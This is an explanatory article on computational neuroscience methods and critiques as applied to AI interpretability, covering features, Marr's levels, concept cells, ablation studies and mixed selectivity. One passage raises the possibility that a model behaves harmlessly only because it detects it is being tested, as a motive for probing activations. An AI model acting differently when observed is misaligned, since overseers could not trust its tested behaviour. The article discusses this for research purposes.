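# Computational neuroscience as a source of methods and critiques for AI interpretability

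## What do the study of brains and the study of trained networks share?

Computational neuroscience is the branch of brain science that treats nervous systems as information processors and tries to explain, usually with mathematical models, what their cells compute. Interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, similarly tries to explain why a trained neural network produces the outputs it does. Neurons inspired the first artificial networks, and interpretability researchers now share many methods with neuroscientists, including sparse coding, lesion experiments and measures of how similar two sets of responses are. They have also inherited the old worry that a person can take a system apart piece by piece and still not understand it.

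### Units, weights and activation space

A neural network consists of simple elements, called units or artificial neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them slightly, over a great many examples, to reduce the network's error on its task.

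For example, a layer of two units might receive an image of two pixels, with brightness *l* on the left and *r* on the right. Unit A has weights 1 and −1, so it computes *l* − *r* and outputs zero if the result is negative. Unit B has weights 1 and 1, so it computes *l* + *r*. An image with *l* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1 gives activations of 0.8 and 1.0. With A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical, the layer's response is the point (0.8, 1.0). The mirror image gives the point (0, 1.0). The plane that holds these points is the layer's activation space, which has one axis for every unit. The activation space of a layer in a large model has thousands of axes, too many to draw, but the geometry works the same way.

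If we brighten the right pixel of the first image to 0.5, the point moves to (0.4, 1.4). Both activations change, although the left pixel has not. Half of A plus half of B is still 0.9, the brightness of the left pixel, and this sum equals the left pixel's brightness in every image where the left pixel is at least as bright as the right. So the two units together represent the left pixel's brightness for these images, though neither does alone. This property lies along the diagonal of the space, and a unit in the next layer with weights of ½ and ½ would compute it. Researchers call a property that a network represents a feature, and they often take a feature to be a direction of this kind.

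"Feature" is harder to define than the example suggests. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, considered possible definitions. Requiring that people be able to name a feature would exclude those that humans don't understand, while counting any function of the input would make "car and cat" as much a feature as "car". Olah preferred to define features as the independent pieces into which a representation can be broken up, though he conceded that this was fuzzy.

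Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, apply the same ingredients to text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the steps in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a list of numbers, which represents a point in a space. A series of layers then moves each point based on the tokens before it. For example, the point for "bat" may start with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The last step converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

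### Why look inside?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. Olah compares it to reverse engineering a program from its machine code alone. The weights correspond to the program, the activations to the contents of memory, and the features to the variables. A weight between two units means little until someone has worked out what the units, or the directions they contribute to, represent, just as a line such as *y* = *x* + 5 means little to a reader who doesn't know what *x* and *y* stand for.

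Olah's argument for this approach rests on the number of possible inputs. If each pixel can take ten brightness levels, a two-pixel image has 100 versions and a hundred-pixel image has 10 to the power of 100, which is too many for any testing programme to cover. Olah says he was once quite invested in the obvious reply, that only realistic inputs matter and these are far fewer. He answers that realistic inputs still vary in too many ways, since any object could enter a photograph from any side. The weights, however, are a finite description of what the network does on every input. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but operating systems are also enormous, and people do eventually make sense of those.

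AI safety researchers have a further reason to study a model's internals. A model might give harmless answers in every test because something in it reliably steers away from harm, or because it detects signs that it is being tested, and the transcripts would look the same. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 experiment in which Bürger and colleagues fed true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, a small language model, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish them using only the model's activations. With some preprocessing, a classifier using layer 12 was right 94 per cent of the time on a test set of clear-cut cases. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that a wrong answer does not always mean that the model could not distinguish true from false. This goes slightly beyond the experiment, because a classifier can find information that the model's later layers never use. Still, the activations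 can plainly contain information that the output leaves out.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called finding out how models work "a task of overriding importance" and says the conventional wisdom for decades was that it was impossible.

### The neuroscientist's problem, with better instruments

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both try to work out what a system computes from data about its parts. Neuroscientists have recordings of when a few cells fire and may have a partial map of how the cells connect, while interpretability researchers have a network's activations and weights. In both cases, each element does something simple, and no designer can explain the whole, because evolution and learning shaped the brain and an automatic procedure set the network's weights.

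In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (March 2021), Olah says he thinks artificial neural networks are far easier to study than brains, though he notes that he knows little about neuroscience. His first reason is that networks are easier to record from. Electrodes reach a limited number of neurons, which the experimenter cannot freely choose, and an animal can sit through only so many stimuli. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit's response to millions of images, without noise, and return the next day to the same units in the same state.

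Neuroscientists have put great effort into mapping the connectome, the graph of which neuron connects to which, but even a complete one would not give the strength of each connection, or whether it excites or inhibits. Anyone who has a copy of an artificial network has all of this information. Intervening is also easier in an artificial network, where silencing a unit is trivial. In brain research, optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off, was a major advance. Olah's examples of interventions on artificial networks include a 2018 study in which researchers removed trees and windows from generated pictures by ablating units, and a 2020 study in which researchers made an agent blind to one particular enemy and left its other skills intact. He also cites a 2021 case in which researchers rewrote a large chunk of a network from scratch and spliced it into the model.

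Olah also lists some less familiar advantages of studying artificial networks. Researchers can start from random noise and adjust the image until a given unit responds strongly. If a unit that responds to dogs yields a whole dog's head, it detects dogs' heads; if it yields only an eye, it probably detects eyes and responds to dogs as a by-product. The method needs constraints on what images may come out, and these affect the answer. Designers of image networks also make many units share the same weights, which leaves far fewer distinct units to study. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, compared with about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. Researchers at different institutions can also study the same unit, such as 4c:447 in InceptionV1, which they all know as a car detector, whereas the neuron in a published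 recording is soon permanently lost. Finally, nobody has to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of the result, although Olah thinks it is worth asking when artificial networks might deserve moral consideration.

Full recording, known weights and exact intervention carry over from the image classifiers of 2021 to language models, but only for people who have the model. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that the weights of many leading systems are not available outside the companies that made them, so outsiders can often study only behaviour. Examining every unit one by one is also less realistic in a model with billions of weights. Optimising the input is harder too, because text comes in separate tokens and a word can't be adjusted gradually the way a pixel's brightness can. The larger uncertainty is whether complete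 access is enough. Olah wrote that researchers who have the weights have, in principle, all they need to reason their way to an understanding. The blog essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* recounts an earlier experiment in which Jonas and Kording tried neuroscience's techniques on a fully simulated microprocessor to see what such access yields.

In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a note he calls rough and says he might not stand by, Olah writes that he used to think the link between brains and trained networks was superficial. He changed his mind because his group kept finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. He now calls the connection very deep, but tells readers to pay careful attention to the differences, especially access to the weights. In 2026 he made his case to neuroscientists in a keynote at their Cosyne conference,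 which an attendee described in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*

### Marr's three levels

On what counts as understanding such a system, both fields most often cite David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision and died in 1980. He argued that an information-processing device needs explanation at several levels, and his standard example was a supermarket cash register.

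The *computational* level describes what a device does and why. A cash register adds, because addition is the only operation that meets shoppers' expectations: buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in two groups, and returning an item should cancel its price. The *algorithmic* level describes how the device represents numbers and what steps it uses to combine them. The register might use decimal digits, adding the rightmost column first and carrying, or it might use binary, in which 5 + 3 becomes 101 + 011 = 1000. The *implementational* level describes what physically carries out the steps, which could be toothed wheels, transistors, or a child with a pencil.

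The levels constrain each other only loosely. Knowing that a cash register adds does not tell anyone whether it works in binary. An engineer could also trace every current through its circuit without noticing that it totals prices, let alone understanding why a shop would want that. Marr thought brain scientists were making the engineer's mistake, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone.

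The computational level seems easy to specify for language models, because people wrote the training objective. Ku and colleagues show how to use that objective to predict behaviour. A system trained to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is a common string of text, even in tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues tested this in 2024 on GPT-4, then a leading model. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This striking result shows that researchers can learn about a model from its behaviour alone, though it leaves open what procedure GPT-4 used to count. Keller and Eisenmann are less sure that the objective settles the computational level, since models show abilities that nobody predicted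 from the objective, the data and the architecture. They observe that evolution's objective is survival and reproduction, yet it produced territorial defence and social bonds.

There is less agreement about where mechanistic interpretability belongs. Ku and colleagues place circuits (connected units or features that together carry out a computation) under implementation, next to recordings from single neurons. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also places the field there. Keller and Eisenmann put the analysis of single units at that level but circuit analysis one level up, with the algorithms. The disagreement seems to be over what counts as the hardware. A circuit is implementation if the units are the hardware, but if the hardware is the computer chip, which is not specific to the model, the trained weights are closer to a program. An older version of the scheme, in Marr's *From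 Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), would have helped. It had a fourth level, between algorithm and hardware, for the particular mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and a circuit in a trained network fits that level rather well.

The level of description can determine whether two researchers think they have found the same thing. Earlier analyses of networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial) disagreed about whether different networks arrive at the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the confusion to comparisons between models at different levels of abstraction. It finds that the circuits differ but that a more abstract description covers them all. The paper places this shared solution at Marr's computational level but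 calls it an algorithm in its title, so even careful users have trouble separating the levels.

### One name, two communities

The history of the word "mechanistic" affects who gets credit for what. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four current uses. The strictest covers only work that establishes causal mechanisms inside a model, while a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to work by one particular community, whatever the method, and some people now apply it to interpretability research in general.

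Olah coined the phrase, which first appeared publicly in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed in the first article, *Zoom In*, that one can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. Most interpretability research then dealt with image classifiers and produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a decision. These maps were under growing suspicion, and Olah has confirmed that he wanted a name to set his work apart from them. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the approach was new in computer vision.

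It was much less new in language processing, which the group took up in 2021, after several of its members had moved to Anthropic. Academics in that field had been looking inside language networks since about 2016. They had trained classifiers on activations, tied single neurons to sentiment or syntax, and checked many of these findings by intervening on the networks. From 2018 they also had a popular workshop of their own. The newcomers often came from outside the field, or from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it could lower the risk. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong. Many academics did not know this community existed, and when they encountered it, several complained publicly that it was reinventing their tools.

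This account comes from one side, since Saphra's own earlier papers are part of the academic work in question, but she and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with most of the field's popularity. The new label attracted money and students, and many academics adopted it. Some in the safety community doubt that the research does much to reduce catastrophic risk.

All this makes it hard to trace which field a method came from. Keller and Eisenmann say the linear classifiers that researchers train on activations are heavily inspired by neuroscience and essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of decoding brain scans. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the same classifiers through a decade of language research and barely mention the brain. They also trace the measures of representational similarity used on language models to the study of word meanings, whereas Keller and Eisenmann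 point to a method devised in 2008 for recordings of human neural activity. Both accounts may be right, since a technique can have more than one source, but a similarity between two methods does not show that one field took its method from the other.

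## Does a single neuron stand for a single concept?

The oldest way to study a neuron is to find out what makes it fire. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to a bar of light at a particular angle. An experimenter can show the animal a bar at many angles, count the cell's electrical pulses each time, and plot the average response against the angle to get the cell's tuning curve. A cell might fire 40 times a second for an upright bar, 20 times for one that leans by 20 degrees, and hardly at all for a flat one. A researcher might conclude from this that the cell stands for upright bars.

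In 1972, the British physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. It held that what a person perceives at any moment corresponds to activity in a small number of highly selective neurons, each of which signals something about as specific as a word. If so, a scientist could explain perception cell by cell. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces a more extreme idea, that each familiar thing has its own cell, to the 1960s, when Jerome Lettvin imagined a "grandmother cell" that responds to the sight of one's grandmother, and Jerzy Konorski proposed similar "gnostic" cells for categories of objects.

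### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Researchers could not test these ideas properly until they recorded from single neurons in people. They did this in epilepsy patients who had electrodes deep in the brain for medical reasons. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed these patients pictures of people, animals and landmarks while recording from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. In 2005 they reported a neuron that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

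In later experiments, the researchers showed patients three pictures of a person and presented the person's name in writing and in speech. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites their finding that one cell in the hippocampus fired for all three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for both forms of her name, and that another cell did the same for Saddam Hussein. A third responded to the actress Halle Berry even when she was masked as Catwoman. A photograph and a spoken name share no sights or sounds, so these cells must respond to something more abstract than appearance. Researchers now usually call them concept cells.

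The paper that quotes these results takes them as evidence for grandmother cells, but several of these cells also responded to something else. The Aniston cell fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and did not fire when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt. The Winfrey cell fired, more weakly, for Whoopi Goldberg. *A theory of the brain*, which also argues for highly selective cells, lists one that responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but no other landmark, and another that responded to a spider and a snake but no other animal.

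The small samples of pictures and cells are a further problem. A cell that responds to one of the pictures in a session might also respond to thousands that nobody showed. If only one cell in a region of 100 million responded to Aniston, researchers who recorded from 100 cells would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Researchers did find such cells, which suggests that many neurons respond to each familiar person.

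Concept cells are also unusual. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) contrast them with cells in the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, where graded tuning curves are found throughout. Even in areas that process complex objects, neurons respond to many stimuli by different amounts. So the recordings show that one cell's activity can be a remarkably good sign of one person's presence, but not that the brain relies on that cell.

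### The same search in artificial networks

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran a similar search on image classifiers and compared their procedure with that of Quian Quiroga's group. They assembled images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. In the networks they studied, a unit applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its response is a coarse map. For each unit, they kept only the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared these with the pixels marked for each concept.

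The score is the area where the two regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If a unit's active region and the region marked "dog" are each 100 pixels and share 50, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, which is generous, since two regions of 100 pixels would pass with 8 in common. They say their comparisons between networks give the same results at other thresholds. They also asked people to judge the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters confirmed an earlier human description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human-written ones.

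Features can lie along any direction in activation space, and a 2013 study found random combinations of units just as interpretable as single ones. To test whether single units are special, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 units. The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could undo it. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Training had evidently aligned many concepts with single units, although the task didn't require it. The alignment is also fragile. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent.

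The overlap score is a correlation, so a unit could match "dog" because it responds to fur or to grass. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues looked for stronger evidence about InceptionV1's curve detectors, units that respond to curved edges at a particular orientation. Images optimised to activate these units consist of curves, and the photographs that activate them most contain curves. When researchers rotate a drawn curve, one unit's response fades as the response of a unit tuned to the next orientation grows, much as in Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Olah's group also read from the weights how each unit assembles a curve from shorter edges in the previous layer. Researchers later rewrote these curve detectors by hand, which is a much harder test than labelling them, because a wrong account of the weights would produce a unit that does something else.

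In 2021, Goh and colleagues described the closest counterpart to the Aniston cell, "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. Olah, who worked on the project, told 80,000 Hours in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* about a unit that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of his written name. Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow" and "lemon". Olah compared these units to the Halle Berry and Jennifer Aniston cells. In both cases, the evidence is that different stimuli with one idea in common activate a single unit. This evidence doesn't show what the brain or CLIP would do without that unit.

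### What happens when researchers remove the selective units?

In a network, anyone can find out. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units one at a time, by fixing their output at zero, and measured how much the network's error rose on images it had not seen in training. They then checked whether the units that mattered most were also the most selective. Their measure of selectivity, adapted from neuroscience, was

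selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and *b* its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

If a network relies mainly on its selective units, removing a more selective unit should do more damage. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage, which can run from −1 to 1, was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing highly selective units was no more damaging than removing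 others.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise their examples, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels when units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five that performed best on new images were more robust to removal than the five that performed worst. Heavy reliance on single units thus seemed to be a sign of poor learning. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading, and that such units might even harm performance.

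Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features. A curve detector is selective for curves, but its class selectivity is low because it responds to wheels, faces and cups. Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from early layers, where such units are common and removal does the most damage. Later layers showed no relationship. A 2018 study by Ukita, described in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), supports this reading. Removing units that were highly selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing less selective ones.

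Redundancy can also make these experiments misleading. If two units carry the same information, removing either one alone does nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a study in which removing single units gave the same result as in the 2018 paper, but removing many at once suggested that selectivity helps a little. Results from language networks also conflict. One team found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing others. Another team removed a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a review was positive, and the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

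Removing selective units also can't show whether the network needed to learn them, because the rest of the network developed with them in place. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos instead penalized class selectivity during training. This did little harm to the networks' performance, and some improved. However, a later paper, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), finds that selectivity does matter for learning in the first few passes through the data.

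Leavitt and Morcos argued more broadly that researchers had relied on appealing pictures instead of falsifiable hypotheses. The claim "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is unfalsifiable because no result would contradict it. "We should find selective neurons" is testable but weak, since such neurons could exist without mattering to the network's function. They proposed a better hypothesis, that if curve-selective units matter, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the units are. If the network instead represents curves across many units, removing the corresponding direction in activation space should do more damage than removing any single unit.

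*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment on a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The researchers measured how well the network could tell one kind of scene from the rest, where guessing would score 50 per cent. For ski resorts it scored 81.4 per cent. The four units whose individual removal hurt this score most matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced the score to 64.0 per cent. Removing the top 20 of the layer's 512 units reduced it to 53.5 per cent, while accuracy across all scenes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. When the researchers instead kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, the network still scored 77.7 per cent on ski resorts. The pattern held on average across all 365 kinds of scene.

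This explains how a unit can matter a lot and still look unimportant in an overall average. With 365 equally common classes, losing one entirely lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. The explanation works less well for the CIFAR-10 result, because losing one of ten classes would noticeably lower the average. No unit stood for "ski resort", and the network recognised one from a handful of simpler things, so the result doesn't support grandmother cells and is closer to what Barlow had in mind.

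Bau and colleagues found similar effects in a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the area of tree in the pictures by 53.3 per cent, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Activating 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but almost never to the sky. These units clearly affect the pictures, though almost half the tree area remained after 20 of them were removed. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks that learned from images without labels. Removing the units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words impaired recognition in different ways.

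Even a unit with a proven role in a network may respond differently from the brain area that shares its label. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026), Dipani and Ratan Murty showed 35 trained networks the images that neuroscientists use to locate face, body and scene areas in human brain scans. All 35 contained units selective for these categories. They then compared the units' average responses to 515 ordinary photographs with scans of eight people who had seen the same pictures. Responses in different people's face areas had a typical correlation of 0.98 after correction for noise. The best network's face units fell 0.32 short of the human level. Face units also distinguished human from animal faces more sharply than the brain's face areas did, and a second set of test images identified very different units.

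Dipani and Ratan Murty removed the selective units and found that the remaining ones predicted brain scans about as well as before. They did not measure how well the network recognised faces, so their preprint doesn't quite show that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence for that claim, alongside Morcos and colleagues. The study also provides little evidence about single cells, because a brain scan pools the activity of a great many neurons. It does establish that "face-selective" is a loose description, which very different patterns of response can satisfy.

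### Units with several unrelated meanings

A defender of the single-neuron view can account for much of this evidence. If 20 units respond to trees, the defender can say that a concept has several units, as it seems to have several cells in the brain. If a cell fires for both a spider and a snake, its concept may be "frightening animal". CLIP has a unit that responds to alarm clocks, pancakes and the early hours of the day, which all fit the concept "morning".

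But some units respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised for the unit showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bonnets as separate things, which suggests that it does not detect some subtle visual property shared by cats and cars. Olah and colleagues called units with several unrelated meanings polysemantic, and found many of them. *Network Dissection* had already shown a unit that responded to both white ellipsoids and jets, but its method kept only the best-matching label for each unit, so it did not count any further meanings.

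A polysemantic unit may respond to cat faces as reliably as a dedicated unit would, and removing it may well harm the recognition of cats. But it still doesn't stand for a single concept, however it is labeled. Interpretability researchers usually explain this as superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Neuroscientists have found cells that combine several task variables, which they call mixed selectivity. In either case, when the cat-and-car unit is active, the next layer can distinguish a cat from a car only by using the simultaneous activity of other units.

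## What can a population of neurons encode that no single neuron shows?

When many neurons carry information jointly, neuroscientists call this a population code. The classic example comes from the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls voluntary movement.

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained monkeys to reach from a central button to whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up, and recorded from single cells as they did so. Of 282 cells, 224 followed a simple rule:

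rate = *b* + *k* cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the actual movement and the cell's preferred direction, *b* is a baseline rate, and *k* is how strongly direction affects the cell. A cosine falls off slowly, so a cell of this kind changes its rate for movements in almost any direction. The researchers found no cells that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions, although monkeys can aim their arms precisely.

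### The population vector

Suppose four cells prefer movements at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees in a plane, each with a baseline of 10 impulses a second and a *k* of 8. For a movement at 30 degrees, the rule gives rates of about 16.9, 14, 3.1 and 6. The second cell alone would be a poor guide to the direction because it also fires 14 times a second for a movement at 150 degrees. Even if someone could rule out 150 degrees, noise that added two impulses a second would shift the estimate from 30 degrees to about 49.

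Georgopoulos and his colleagues combined the cells by treating each as an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the cell's rate minus its baseline, and a negative value reverses the arrow. The four differences are 6.9, 4, −6.9 and −4. The first and third arrows point to 0 degrees and add up to 13.9, while the second and fourth point to 90 degrees and add up to 8. The sum of all four, the population vector, points to exactly 30 degrees. Two extra impulses from the second cell would move the estimate only to 36 degrees.

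The sum works because the preferred directions are evenly spread. Without the fourth cell, the sum would point to 16 degrees. In the monkeys, preferred directions covered the whole space around the starting point, and the population vector from all 224 cells missed the true direction by 15.8 degrees on average. With 12 randomly chosen cells, the average error was about 30 degrees. In related experiments, the vector pointed towards the coming movement before the arm started to move, and while the monkey waited for the signal to go.

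However, the researchers added up the arrows themselves, and the result doesn't show that anything in the brain does the same. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System than Representational Tuning* (2016) favours a rival account, in which the activity of motor cortex evolves by its own rules and tuning to direction is not central.

### Cells that mix variables

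All the cells in this example depend on the same variable, so adding more of them mainly improves the measurement. A population can do something new when its cells respond to combinations of variables.

Suppose a monkey sees either a star or a circle, under either red or blue light. Let *a* be 1 for a star and 0 for a circle, and let *b* be 1 for blue light and 0 for red. A cell has *pure selectivity* if its firing rate depends on only one variable, as in 5 + 10*a*. It has *linear mixed selectivity* if its rate depends on both and their effects add, as in 5 + 10*a* + 4*b*, where a star adds 10 under either light. It has *nonlinear mixed selectivity* if its rate depends on both but their effects don't add, as in 5 + 10*ab*, which is 15 for a star under blue light and 5 for the other three combinations. An experimenter has to test all four combinations to tell these cells apart.

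Now suppose the monkey must press a lever for stars under red light and for circles under blue light. It should press when exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1, a rule called "exclusive or" (XOR). Could a neuron further along compute this? The simplest model of such a neuron is a linear readout, an artificial neuron that responds if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold.

If the readout receives only *a* and *b*, it can't. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*. For a circle under red light the sum is 0 and the readout must stay silent, so *t* can't be negative. It must respond to a star under red light and to a circle under blue light, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ exceeds *t* as well, and the readout wrongly responds to a star under blue light. A linear mixed cell doesn't help, because it only supplies more of *a* and *b*. A cell that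 codes the product *ab* solves the problem:

| Picture and light | *a* | *b* | *ab* | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle, blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Star, red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Star, blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The readout follows the rule with weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of ½. In activation space, the first two cells put the four situations at the corners of a square, and no straight line can separate one diagonal pair of corners from the other. The product cell adds a third axis and moves one corner along it, so that a plane can separate the two pairs.

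### The prefrontal cortex during a memory task

Neurons that mix variables are common in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that is important for following rules and planning. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that such neurons must be common. Training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal cells, so if each cell served only one task, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks.

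In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, including Fusi and Miller, published the experiment that made mixed selectivity famous. They analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. In each trial, the monkeys saw two objects in sequence, the first from a set of four and the second from the remaining three, and had to remember both objects and their order. In some blocks of trials, they then saw a second sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In other blocks, they saw three objects at once and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. There were 24 conditions, with four possible first objects, three possible second objects for each, and two tasks.

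Many cells responded to unusual combinations of task, objects and order. One fired mostly when object A or D followed object C in the recall task. To find out how much information such responses carry, the researchers added noise to each neuron's activity until its average rate was the same in both tasks, but preserved the differences between individual conditions. By the usual definition, no cell was then selective for the task. A decoder (a classifier that learns to read a variable from activity) could still identify the task from the population. It did no better than chance early in the trial, but its accuracy climbed towards that for the unaltered data as the monkey saw more objects. The identities of the two objects could also still be decoded after this treatment.

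A simple hypothetical cell shows how this can happen. It fires 10 times a second for object C in the recognition task and for object D in the recall task, and is silent for the two reverse combinations. Its average is 5 in both tasks, but a decoder that learns from other cells which object the monkey saw can read the task from this one. It also makes sense that accuracy should rise during the trial, because at the start there is no object for the task to combine with. Hu and colleagues describe the result as decoding after the exclusion of selective neurons, but Rigotti's group kept all the neurons and equalised their averages. This is a stricter test, because after exclusion a decoder could still pool slight preferences from many cells that look unselective individually.

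The researchers also wanted to know the dimensionality of the activity, meaning the number of axes needed to place the points for the 24 conditions. This is hard to measure directly because noise scatters the points in every direction. So they estimated how many ways of dividing the conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn, testing it on trials it had not trained on. In the star-and-circle example, there are 16 ways to sort four situations into "press" and "don't press". A linear readout of the pure cells can learn 14 of them, all except XOR and its opposite, and adding the product cell lets it learn all 16. The base-2 logarithm of this count gives the dimensionality, which can't exceed the number of conditions.

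There are 2^24 ways, or about 16.8 million, to divide 24 conditions into two groups. While the monkeys held both objects in memory, the estimated dimensionality of the prefrontal data came close to the maximum of 24. Simulated cells with pure selectivity and the same noise gave fewer than 8 dimensions, or fewer than 256 divisions. To reach the maximum, the researchers had to enlarge the population with artificial neurons, made by swapping the object labels on real ones. They checked that this added no spurious dimensions, but the highest estimate still assumes that the unrecorded cells resemble the recorded ones.

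They then compared correct trials with errors in the recall task, because the monkeys made too few mistakes in the recognition task. The comparison covered the recall task's 12 conditions and the 121 neurons with enough data. Dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and fell significantly on error trials. A decoder could still identify the two objects equally well on both kinds of trial, so the monkeys didn't seem to have forgotten what they saw. The difference in dimensionality remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but practically vanished when they subtracted the nonlinear part.

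Nobody manipulated the nonlinear mixing, so the data can't establish that its breakdown caused the monkeys' errors. A lapse of attention could have weakened the mixing and separately caused the mistake. Rigotti and colleagues speculated that activity unrelated to the task might intrude on error trials, and wrote only that nonlinear mixing "might be important" for correct responses. Silencing cells wouldn't settle the question either, since it would remove the linear and nonlinear parts of their responses together. And a decoder's ability to learn 16.8 million divisions doesn't show that any neuron in the monkey uses more than a few of them.

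It is also uncertain how common strong nonlinear mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) found only limited amounts in both areas. One explanation for mixing is that cells receive random connections from many others and combine their inputs. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) found that random wiring only partly explained the mixing in prefrontal recordings. The rewiring in the title follows the idea that connections strengthen between cells that are active together, which would make the mixing partly a product of learning.

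### The price of flexibility

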